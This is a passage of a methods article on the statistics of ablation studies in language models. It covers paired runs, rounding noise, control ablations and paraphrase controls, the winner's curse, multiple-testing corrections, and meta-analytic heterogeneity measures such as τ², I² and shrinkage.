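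Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested pairing on comparisons between models. On multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, pairing reduced the number of samples needed to compare two Llama models of different sizes by 40%, and by up to 75% for more similar models. It made essentially no difference when the models were very dissimilar. An ablation that changes little should resemble a comparison between similar models. However, Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that when an answer is a single token, the experimenter can often read its probability directly, which makes both sampling and pairing unnecessary.

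The paired runs diverge as outputs get longer. If the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions is d, no method can make both runs pick the same token with probability above 1 − d. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) found that sharing random numbers often comes close to this limit on real next-token distributions. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) proves that sharing random numbers makes this probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). Multiplying each bound over the tokens of the output gives bounds on the chance that the two texts are still identical. The table assumes d is 0.01 at every step.

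| Tokens written | Chance that the two outputs are still identical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% to 99.0% |
| 10 | 82% to 90% |
| 100 | 14% to 37% |
| 500 | 0.005% to 0.7% |

Once the texts differ, the model applies the same random numbers to different choices, and the runs soon become almost unrelated. The scores can still agree if the outputs split only after the answer is settled, or if they differ only in wording. Corvelo Benz and colleagues didn't measure this decay directly, but they found that pairing runs saved at least 10% of samples for 61% of Qwen model pairs on mathematics problems answered with a single number, and for only 32% on programming problems, which require longer answers. This is only weak evidence that pairing helps less with longer outputs, because the tasks differ in other ways too. For long chains of thought, pairing probably helps little unless the ablation comes near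 the end.

The experimenter can check whether pairing helped by calculating the standard error from the paired differences, as their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs. This standard error is correct either way, whereas the formula for independent runs omits the covariance between paired runs.

In an ablation study, each combination of problem and run should have its own seed, shared only by the intact and ablated versions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 500 multiple-choice questions 100 times. When all the questions in a pass shared a seed, the random numbers pushed many answers towards the same letter. The share of each letter varied between passes 11.8 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.03 times when every answer had its own seed. The extra variation did not show in the total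 number correct, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

### Scoring fixed text

Scoring existing text by log-probability involves no sampling error, only rounding error, because the model draws no tokens. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using next-token probabilities to reduce variance.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding errors can vary with the batch of prompts even when the seed is fixed. Keeping the batches identical prevents this variation, as does using software whose results don't depend on the batch.

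*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured the variation by repeating prompts 50 times alongside other prompts on a single processor, using four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of these varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the repeats, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, but the underlying logits varied by similar amounts at every probability.

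If rounding shifts the logit of an answer by a small amount ε while the other logits stay fixed, the answer's probability p changes by about p(1 − p)ε, but its log-probability changes by about (1 − p)ε. With ε = 0.02, the log-probability changes by 0.0002 when p is 0.99 and by 0.02 when p is 0.01. Rounding therefore adds more noise to log-probability effects on problems where the model gives the right answer a low probability.

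Rounding rarely changes a short answer at temperature zero. When Ali collected 48,000 such answers from 24 models twice, using settings meant to make the software deterministic, only six differed. Commercial services offer less control. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that log-probabilities often fluctuate between identical requests, partly because a service may send them to different machines. An experimenter using such a service should alternate intact and ablated requests, so that a change in the service over time isn't mistaken for an effect of the ablation.

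If the model wrote the fixed text, the measured effect again has sampling error. Suppose an experimenter ablates the same prompt token in five sampled reasoning traces for one problem and measures effects of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 on the answer's log-probability. Each number may be almost exact for its trace, but the mean of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16 as an estimate for the problem. A study that scores only one trace per problem can't measure this error.

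### What a bootstrap over problems leaves out

A bootstrap over problems draws a new set of problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean effect. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the mean would vary with a different sample of problems. But each problem keeps the same measured effect, so the procedure can't show how much that effect would change if the model ran on the problem again.

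In the earlier example, the unit does nothing and the model solves each problem half the time. With one run per condition on each of 100 problems, the measured effect might be 1 on 25 problems, −1 on another 25 and 0 on the rest. A model that gives the same answer on every run would produce the same measured effects if the unit really helped on 25 problems and hurt on 25. The bootstrap uses only the measured effects, so it gives the mean a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. But the standard error of the effect measured on a single problem is 0.71 in the first case and zero in the second.

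Only repeated runs can distinguish the two cases. If the experimenter reruns the study, the new effects will match the old ones exactly in the deterministic case and be unrelated to them in the other. With several runs per condition, the experimenter can estimate each problem's error using the formula at the start of this section or a bootstrap over that problem's runs, though the bootstrap still fails when all the runs agree.

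Repeatedly drawing smaller subsets from a fixed pool of runs can also make results look more stable than they are. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used this method to decide how many runs were enough, and noted that the interval across subsets shrinks automatically as their size approaches that of the pool. With a pool of 25 runs, every subset of 25 is the same, so the interval has zero width however much the runs vary.

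The best way to estimate the average noise between runs is to calculate the variance within each problem and then average over problems. Comparing the study's overall score from one complete pass to the next discards most of the information. In Wang's example, with 100 questions and five runs of each, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

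## Checks and controls for a measured effect

Repeated runs can show that an effect is larger than sampling error, but not that the unit caused it. The code may have ablated something else, or any edit of the same size may change the model's output just as much. If the experimenter picked the effect because it was the largest of hundreds, some of its size is probably due to chance.

### Checking what the code removed

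Huang's misplaced ablation, which gave head scores almost unrelated to the correct ones, is an easy mistake to make. Each of the twelve heads in a GPT-2 small attention block produces its own list of numbers. The block joins the lists and multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection, so every number it returns mixes all twelve heads. For example, if a block has two heads that output 2 and 3, and it returns their sum and difference, the result is (5, −1). Removing the first head should give (3, −3). Setting the first returned number to zero gives (0, −1), which removes part of both heads' contributions and leaves part of the first head's contribution in place.

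Huang found this error in existing code. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 small, the incorrect and correct scores were again almost unrelated (correlation 0.001). The faulty code ran without errors and changed the model's output, so nothing looked wrong. Huang now runs automatic tests before each experiment. They check that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's numbers before the mixing, that it leaves the other heads alone, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly.

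Ablation code can also fail by leaving the model unchanged. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested a method that is supposed to find the attention heads responsible for social bias. In an early run, the ablation code had silently detached from the model, and the results looked like a real finding of no effect. Alam then required every ablation to change the generated text and to shift the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of more than 0.0001. This check catches an ablation that does nothing, but it would pass Huang's misplaced one, so a study needs both kinds of test. For edits to a prompt, comparing the original and edited token lists before running the model is enough.

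Evidence that an ablation took effect matters most when the result is null. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Ablating the top 50 barely changed how well the model predicted the results of switching genes off (0.704 before, 0.701 after, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). Ablating top-ranked heads moved the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads, so the ablation did take effect and the prediction didn't depend on those heads.

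Broken output can also look like an effect. Alam's score was the share of classifiable answers in which the model picked one social group over another, for example as more trustworthy. Ablating one set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered this share by 12.7 percentage points, which looks like successful debiasing, but 31% of the answers had become unclassifiable. When the score is accuracy, garbled answers usually count as wrong, so the ablated unit looks important for the task when it may only be important for producing readable text. Counting unusable answers separately in each condition reveals both problems.

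### Comparing a unit with others like it

Ablating almost any component does some damage, so the effect of ablating a chosen head means little without knowing the effect of ablating other heads. Huang divided 200 copying problems into two halves, used one half to pick the five heads with the largest effects, and measured those heads again on the other half. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 1,000 more with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. These controls required no further ablations, because Huang had already measured every head on its own. The table gives average effects per head on the log-probability of the right answer, in nats.

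| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads, on new problems | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Chosen heads, copying effect minus arithmetic effect | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying effect minus arithmetic effect | 0.011 | 0.023 |

None of the 1,000 random sets did as well as the chosen heads. The usual p-value for such a comparison is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of control sets and k is the number that do at least as well as the chosen set. Here the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

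This test is easier to pass than the p-value suggests, because the ranking of heads was nearly identical in the two halves of the data. The top five from one half were therefore bound to beat random heads in the other. Passing shows that the effects are reproducible and unusually large, but not that the heads have anything to do with copying. Four of the five were in the first two layers, whose output feeds every later layer, so their position could also explain the large effects.

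Huang therefore subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The difference for the chosen heads was 0.139 nats, so ablating them also worsened performance on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, even though GPT-2 small can't do arithmetic at all. About 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). Huang then reran the experiment once with 500 problems per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The advantage over random heads remained, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the heads did pass the test for specificity (p = 0.001). So some heads in GPT-2 small reliably matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they matter for copying in particular. The subtraction is also rough, since a nat may not mean the same thing on a task the model nearly always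 gets right as on one it always gets wrong.

One random set is not enough, because results can vary widely between sets. Alam drew ten random sets, matched by layer, for Qwen2.5-7B. The nine that left the output usable gave unfairness rates from 64.1% to 100%, compared with 76.2% without ablation. A study that used only one set could have concluded that random ablation reduces bias, increases it or has no effect. Even ten sets can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used 500 random directions in the model's internal space, which allows a p-value as low as 0.002.

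Matching control heads by layer may not be enough, because heads in the same layer can differ greatly in how much they write to the residual stream. *ObserverBench* (2026) paired each of its eight selected heads with a control from the same layer that had a similar output size and attended about as selectively. It chose the controls without looking at their ablation effects, since choosing controls that have no effect would guarantee a positive result. It then compared the two groups on 256 prompts not used in the selection.

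A random control measures the effect of a typical ablation, which may be large. In Geneformer, for example, ablating 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small but clear drop, while ablating the 50 top-ranked heads had no detectable effect.

When ablating the chosen unit has no effect, the study also needs a positive control, an ablation that should have an effect if the method works. Ablating Alam's supposed bias heads did not reduce unfairness in any usable run. To check that the experiment could have detected a change, Alam used the same scoring rule to select heads that were active when the model declined to choose between groups. Ablating those heads turned 21 refusals into choices across two models and no choices into refusals.

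### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

The natural control for an edit to text is another edit that shouldn't affect the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped all the gendered words in 919 medical diagnosis questions where the patient's gender was irrelevant. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference was well within chance (p = 0.27), so the changes after the swap are not good evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038), so the swap probably had a small effect of its own on that model.

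The paraphrases had to match the swaps in size because bigger rewordings change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked a Llama model whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. To match the sizes, they measured the share of tokens that each swap changed, then had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed about the same share, giving it up to 50 attempts with feedback. If no attempt came within half a percentage point, they kept the closest one that didn't exceed the target. In one 58-token question, the swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

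The statistical test compares the two edits within each problem. Let d measure how far an edit moves the model's answer probabilities. Yang and colleagues mainly used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds 1. For problem i,

D_i = d(original, targeted edit) − d(original, paraphrase),

and a one-sided t-test asks whether the average D_i is above zero. Some prompts are touchy about any change, and taking the difference within each prompt removes much of that variation. For scores such as the share of changed answers, which exist only for the whole dataset, they used a bootstrap that kept each problem's two edits together.

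They then reanalysed a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The study used 100 patient descriptions. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three medical questions, five scores and two models. Only five were significant after correction, all involving the smaller model and a "colorful" edit that added exclamations and words like "very". These five results deserve some caution because GPT-5.2 often couldn't write a paraphrase that changed as much text as the colorful edits did. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases matched closely, so poor matching doesn't explain those null results, though the small sample could.

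Repeated runs of the original prompt would not have been a sufficient control. When Yang and colleagues compared each edit only with the model's run-to-run variation, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference between their results.

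A strict control can hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked whether theirs did. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed its answer 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. A more useful check used 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" by about 0.5. The swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of 0.5 to alter its choice.

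Yang and colleagues found this bias so clearly because they used the direction of the change. Half the swaps went from male to female and half from female to male, so any general reaction to editing affected both halves equally and cancelled out in the comparison. Tests that use only the size of a change lack this advantage. In another reanalysis, stating that a person was Black instead of white raised a 70-billion-parameter model's log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios. Yang and colleagues found this effect indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing, but they used only unsigned scores. A shift that usually goes in one direction could be real even if paraphrases cause equally large changes in both directions, so their result is weak evidence against an effect.

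An ablation study should compare the signed effect of the ablation, Δ, with the signed effect of the control edit, looking at the spread across problems as well as the mean. If control paraphrases raise accuracy by 0.3 on some problems and lower it by 0.3 on others, their mean effect can be zero, but a similar spread among deletions would not be evidence that the deleted token's role varies.

### When a paraphrase is a fair control for a deletion

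Deleting a token often disrupts both fluency and meaning, which a paraphrase preserves. The broken text alone might explain why accuracy collapsed when Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working", and a few more edits could settle whether it does.

| Edit | Is the meaning of "hard-working" kept? | Is the text still fluent? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "hard", leaving "-working" | No | No |
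| Replace "hard-working" with "diligent" | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite the sentence without the idea | No | Yes |
| Delete a fragment of some other word | Yes | No |

If accuracy also collapses with "diligent", the model depends on the exact wording. If accuracy holds with "diligent" but collapses when the sentence is rewritten without the idea, the model depends on the meaning. If deleting a fragment of another word lowers accuracy just as much, broken text is more likely the cause. Clarke and colleagues deleted every token in turn, so their data already contain many comparisons of this last kind.

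A paraphrase is a fair control for the claim that a token matters more than the choice of words. Deleting other tokens is a better control for the claim that one token matters more than others, as Zeng and colleagues did with random windows of reasoning text.

The control edit should also be at a comparable position. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) made the same kind of random replacement at four positions in a sentence, at two stages of a model's training. All four replacements changed the score, so an effect at one position proved little by itself. Only the effect at the second mention of a name changed sign between the two stages.

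Paraphrases can be too strict a control. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, rewording a medical case may shift its emphasis and so change the best answer. Such changes make the control's effects larger and real effects harder to detect. Researchers should at least check that each paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged.

One paraphrase per problem is enough to compare averages across many problems. It isn't enough to show that a deletion had an unusual effect on one problem, because that paraphrase might have been unusually mild or disruptive. The experimenter then needs a set of control edits to that problem. The formula for random heads applies again, so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 edits. At 100 runs per edit, that is 1,900 runs for one problem, which is practical for a few striking cases but not for a whole dataset.

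### Why the largest effect is overstated

Suppose an experimenter deletes each of 200 tokens from a problem that the model solves half the time, and none of the deletions has any effect. With 100 runs per deletion, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.05. The lowest of the 200 accuracies will be, on average, about 2.75 standard errors below the true value, so the token that seems most important will appear to lower accuracy by about 0.14. With ten tokens the figure would be 0.08, and with 1,000 it would be 0.16.

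The same thing happens, less severely, when some tokens do matter. Among tokens with similar true effects, those whose errors happen to inflate their estimates rank highest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it in rankings of language models, where the top score corresponds to the largest effect. They estimated that the leading score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points too high.

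Measuring the top-ranked token again on fresh data removes the selection bias. In the example, the first round takes 20,000 ablated runs. The experimenter could then ablate each of the ten tokens with the largest estimated effects in 400 more runs, and add 400 new intact runs. The estimates from these 4,400 runs would each have a standard error of about 0.035 and no selection bias, provided the experimenter reports them alone, because pooling them with the first round would bring some of the bias back.

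The claim determines which data must be new. A claim about a token in one problem needs only new runs of that problem. A claim about a head, or about a slot in a template, covers many problems, so the second round needs problems that were not used in the selection, as in Huang's study. New runs on the old problems would correct for lucky sampling but not for a lucky choice of problems.

If fresh data are too expensive, the experimenter can estimate the bias and subtract it. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from the full set, found the leader in each, and recorded how far its score there exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled down the average excess to estimate the bias for the full number of tasks. To test the method, they chose leaders on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the typical error in the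 leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. *MUSE* (2025) describes alternatives, such as shrinking extreme estimates or calculating intervals that account for the selection.

### Testing many units at once

Selection also distorts p-values. With a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty units with no effect will pass, so 60 such tests produce about three false positives (*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, 2026). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 tokens, the threshold becomes 0.00025, which limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. Asiaee recommends reporting the uncorrected estimates alongside corrected intervals so readers can see how much selection matters.

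The Bonferroni correction misses many real effects when there are hundreds of units. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the flagged units, at a chosen level q. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k units. With 200 tokens and q = 0.1, a token flagged on its own needs a p-value of at most 0.0005. But if 20 tokens have p-values below 0.01, the procedure flags all 20, and about two of them may be false.

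*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of their 129 discoveries are false. This guarantee holds on average over many studies, so the proportion of false discoveries in any one study could be higher, especially if the tests share a source of error.

### A census of 200 banned tokens

In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one, then tested whether the smaller model relied on the tokens where the two still disagreed. They took 200 of these tokens and banned them one at a time, setting the token's logit to minus infinity at every step so the model could never write it. They flagged a token if banning it changed accuracy by at least one percentage point and a bootstrap test gave p < 0.05.

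| Benchmark | Accuracy with no ban | Tokens whose ban lowered accuracy | Tokens whose ban raised accuracy | False flags expected if no token matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 75.0% | 7 (3.5%) | 0 | 10 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.2% | 3 (1.5%) | 0 | 10 |

The last column is 200 × 0.05. The one-point minimum hardly reduces this number, because a change has to be larger than one point to be significant anyway. Chance alone would produce about 20 flags over the two benchmarks, and the search produced ten. No token survived a Bonferroni correction, or Benjamini–Hochberg even with q = 0.2, and no token was flagged on both benchmarks. The flagged tokens on MATH-500 include "arms" and "tech", which have no obvious role in mathematics.

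In their main text, Jiang and colleagues call these few tokens indispensable to the model's reasoning. In an appendix, they more cautiously describe the individual tokens as candidates and base their argument on the direction of the effects. They argue that if the flagged tokens were false positives, each effect would be equally likely to go in either direction, so the chance that all ten would be harmful is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.001 (0.002 for a two-sided test).

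That calculation treats the ten flags as independent, but all 200 tests on a benchmark share one baseline. Suppose no token matters and the measured baseline accuracy is one standard error too high, which is not unusual. Every ban then looks slightly harmful. A token is flagged as harmful if its banned run is only 1.77 standard errors too low, instead of 2.77, while a helpful flag requires a run 3.77 standard errors too high. Among 200 tokens, this gives about eight harmful flags and almost certainly no helpful ones, which is very close to the result on MATH-500. A smaller baseline error in the same direction would account for the IFEval result. The ten flags may therefore reflect little more than the direction of two baseline errors, and both errors would make bans look harmful one time in four.

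The tokens may still matter. Measuring a new baseline for each benchmark and rerunning the ten flagged tokens would mostly settle whether they do, using about 3% of the compute of the original search.

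## Separating real variation across problems from noise

Suppose an experimenter deletes the same clause of a template from forty problems, and runs each problem 20 times with the clause and 20 times without it. The estimated drops in accuracy have a mean of 20 percentage points and a standard deviation of 20 points. The deletion seems to do nothing or help on some problems, and to lower accuracy by more than 50 points on a few. But with only 20 runs per condition, each estimate has a large error, so the effects would vary across problems even if the clause mattered equally in all of them. The experimenter can estimate the variance this error produces and subtract it from the observed variance.

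### The two parts of the observed variance

Write the estimated effect on problem i as

Δ̂_i = Δ_i + e_i,

where Δ_i is the true effect and e_i is the sampling error. The error averages zero on every problem, so it is uncorrelated with the true effect, and the variances add:

Var(Δ̂) = τ² + v̄.

Here τ² is the heterogeneity (the variance of the true effects across problems), and v̄ is the average sampling variance. This is the law of total variance, which Wang also applies to differences between two models.

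The sampling variance for one problem is the square of its standard error. If the model succeeds in 80% of intact runs and 60% of ablated runs, it is 0.16/20 + 0.24/20 = 0.02. Suppose the average over the forty problems is also 0.02. The observed variance is 0.20² = 0.04, so

τ² = 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02.

Half of the observed variance is noise. The true effects have a standard deviation of τ = √0.02 = 0.14, not 0.20.

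For k problems, the general estimator is

τ̂² = S² − v̄, where S² = Σ(Δ̂_i − Δ̄)² / (k − 1)

and Δ̄ is the mean of the estimated effects. It comes from medical meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate trials. Each problem takes the place of a trial, and its runs take the place of the patients. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, compare 16 estimators of τ² and credit this one to Hedges and Olkin. It is unbiased for differences between two rates if the estimates of the sampling variances are unbiased too. That requires dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by n − 1 instead of n. Dividing by n makes the noise estimate 5% too small with 20 runs and 20% too small with five, and the estimator counts the missing noise as real variation. With one run per condition, n − 1 is zero and no estimate of the noise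 is possible.

The errors on different problems must also be independent, so each problem needs its own random seeds. The calculation should cover one unit at a time, because tokens from the same problem share a baseline, which makes their errors correlated.

If the true effects are all equal, S² will fall below v̄ about half the time, making the estimate of τ² negative. Researchers usually report zero in such cases, but Veroniki and colleagues point out that this biases the estimator upwards. With this practice, a unit with no real variation in the forty-problem design would get an average estimate of about 0.0018, equivalent to a τ of 0.04. A study that averages τ² over many units should therefore keep the negative values.

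### The range of true effects

If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within 1.96τ of the mean, between −0.08 and 0.48. Using the observed standard deviation instead of τ would give a range of −0.19 to 0.59. Using τ also lowers the estimated share of problems on which the model does better without the clause, from 16% to 8%.

The confidence interval for the mean is much narrower, from 0.14 to 0.26. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical trials, warn that readers often mistake this interval for the range of effects. It shrinks as the number of problems grows, whereas the range of true effects does not. They recommend a prediction interval,

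M ± t √(τ² + SE(M)²),

where M is the mean effect, SE(M) is its standard error, and t comes from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example this is 0.20 ± 2.02 × √(0.02 + 0.001), or −0.09 to 0.49. It is slightly wider than the first range because it allows for error in the estimates.

### Cochran's Q and I²

Cochran's Q tests whether sampling error alone could explain the spread. It divides each squared deviation from the mean by that problem's sampling variance:

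Q = Σ (Δ̂_i − Δ̄_w)² / v_i,

where Δ̄_w is a mean that weights each problem by 1/v_i. If the true effects are all equal, Q should be close to its degrees of freedom, k − 1. If every problem in the example has a sampling variance of 0.02, then Q = 39 × 0.04 / 0.02 = 78 on 39 degrees of freedom. Equal effects would produce a value this large only about once in 5,000 studies.

This is strong evidence that the effects differ, but Q doesn't measure how much. Deeks and colleagues note that the test often misses real variation when studies are few or small, and detects trivial variation when there are many. An ablation study with thousands of problems can easily produce a tiny p-value for differences too small to matter.

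I² is the share of the observed variance that is real:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = (78 − 39) / 78 = 50%.

This share depends on the number of runs as well as on the model. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed this with 70 trials of a treatment for heart attacks. They simulated the same trials with greater precision, as if each had enrolled more patients. With 64 times the precision, I² rose from 18.6% to 96.0%. The estimates of τ² varied between 0.008 and 0.028 with no systematic trend.

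The next table does the same for the forty problems, keeping τ at 0.14.

| Runs per condition | Average sampling variance | Expected standard deviation of measured effects | Expected Q | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 49 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 78 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.15 | 234 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.14 | 1,989 | 98% |

With five runs, a typical p-value would be about 0.14, and a researcher might conclude that the unit works the same way on every problem. With 1,000 runs of the same model on the same problems, I² would be close to its maximum.

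Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide in which an I² of 30% to 60% may be moderate heterogeneity and 50% to 90% may be substantial, so the example's 50% falls in both ranges. They advise against simple thresholds. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I 2 in Meta‐Analysis* adds that the developers of I² never meant such ranges as decision rules. τ describes how much a unit's importance varies better than I² does, because it is on the same scale as the effect and doesn't grow or shrink with the number of runs.

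### How uncertain τ² is

An estimate of τ² from forty problems is imprecise. Veroniki and colleagues recommend the Q-profile method for calculating a confidence interval. It adds a trial value of τ² to each sampling variance in Q:

Q(τ²) = Σ (Δ̂_i − Δ̄_w)² / (τ² + v_i),

with weights of 1/(τ² + v_i) in the mean. At the true τ², this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval contains every value of τ² that puts Q(τ²) between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution. For 39 degrees of freedom these are 23.7 and 58.1. In the example Q(τ²) = 1.56 / (τ² + 0.02), so the limits are

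1.56/58.1 − 0.02 = 0.007 and 1.56/23.7 − 0.02 = 0.046.

The standard deviation of the true effects could therefore be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.21. If it is 0.08, the model does better without the clause on fewer than 1% of problems; if it is 0.21, on about 18%. The study shows convincingly that the effects vary, but not whether the clause does harm on a noticeable share of problems.

*The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites surveys in which the median medical meta-analysis had between three and seven studies. Ablation studies usually include many more problems than that but often run each one only a few times, so their estimate of the noise is more likely to be the weak point.

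### Agreement between two halves of the runs

Split-half reliability gives the same answer from the runs themselves, without a formula for the sampling variance. The experimenter divides each problem's runs at random into two halves, here with ten intact and ten ablated runs in each, and estimates every problem's effect twice. Each estimate now has a sampling variance of 0.04. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the only thing they share is the true effect, and the expected correlation across problems is

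r = τ² / (τ² + 0.04) = 0.02 / 0.06 = 0.33.

This is the reliability of a study with half as many runs. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of the full data:

2r / (1 + r) = 0.667 / 1.333 = 0.5.

The result equals τ²/(τ² + v̄), so it matches the I² of 50%.

One random split can be unusually favourable, so *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) averages over 1,000 splits of its survey respondents. Averaging removes the variation due to the choice of split, but not the error from having only forty problems. With forty problems, a correlation of 0.33 from one split has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.58.

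The intact runs need to be split as well as the ablated ones. Suppose the clause has the same effect on every problem, but both halves use all 20 intact runs as their baseline. If the success rate is 0.8 with the clause and 0.6 without it, the shared baseline error produces a correlation of 0.25 between the halves, which the Spearman–Brown correction raises to 0.40. The study would then report moderately reliable differences between problems when there are none.

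To find out whether the differences between problems are reproducible, the experimenter has to divide each problem's runs into two halves, so that every problem appears in both. The splits in earlier sections answer a different question. Huang and Mishra divided the problems themselves into halves to see whether the same heads or neurons ranked highest in both. A head can easily pass that test even if its effects on individual problems are mostly noise.

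*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this design to measure how irrelevant text in the prompt affects each question, running each question 20 times with the text and 20 times without it. Over eight models, the correlation between halves averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and 0.50 on HLE, a set of very hard questions. On MMLU-Pro it ranged from 0.60 to 0.87, which Spearman–Brown converts to reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.93, so most of the variation across questions was real for every model. However, the effects on individual questions were nearly uncorrelated between models. Noise can't explain this, because a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

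The reliability of the measured effects limits how strongly any predictor can correlate with them. In the forty-problem study, even a perfect predictor of the true effects would have a correlation of only √0.5 = 0.71 with the measured effects. If the predictor is noisy too, the maximum correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which studies the effects of attention heads, calls effects reliable when the correlation between halves is at least 0.6 and unresolvable when it is below 0.3. When effects are unresolvable, a weak correlation with some property of the heads is not evidence that the property is irrelevant. These cut-offs are conventions, but the forty-problem study, with a correlation of 0.33 between halves, would be only just above the unresolvable range.

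Reliable scores don't guarantee reliable effects. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that differences between problems made up 59% to 95% of the variance in models' scores on a coding benchmark. Much of that variance comes from some problems being harder than others. Subtracting the ablated score from the intact score removes the shared difficulty but combines the noise of both scores. In the forty-problem example, effects measured with one run per condition would have a reliability of 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05.

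### The best estimate for one problem

Suppose one of the forty problems has a measured effect of 0.60. Its true effect is probably smaller, because true effects near 0.40 are much more common than true effects near 0.80. A measured 0.60 is therefore more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. If the true effects and the errors are both normal, the best estimate moves the measured effect towards the mean:

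Δ̃_i = Δ̄ + B(Δ̂_i − Δ̄), where B = τ² / (τ² + v_i).

Here B is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. This adjustment, called shrinkage, also reduces the error. The measured effect alone gives a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.88, while the interval around the shrunken estimate is 0.20 to 0.60.

Shrinkage can change how a result is interpreted. It moves a measured effect of −0.20 on a problem, which would suggest that the clause does harm, to a best estimate of zero, and it moves a measured effect of zero to 0.10. Shrinkage also counteracts the winner's curse, but fresh runs are better for a problem that will feature prominently in a paper because they don't rely on the normal distribution.

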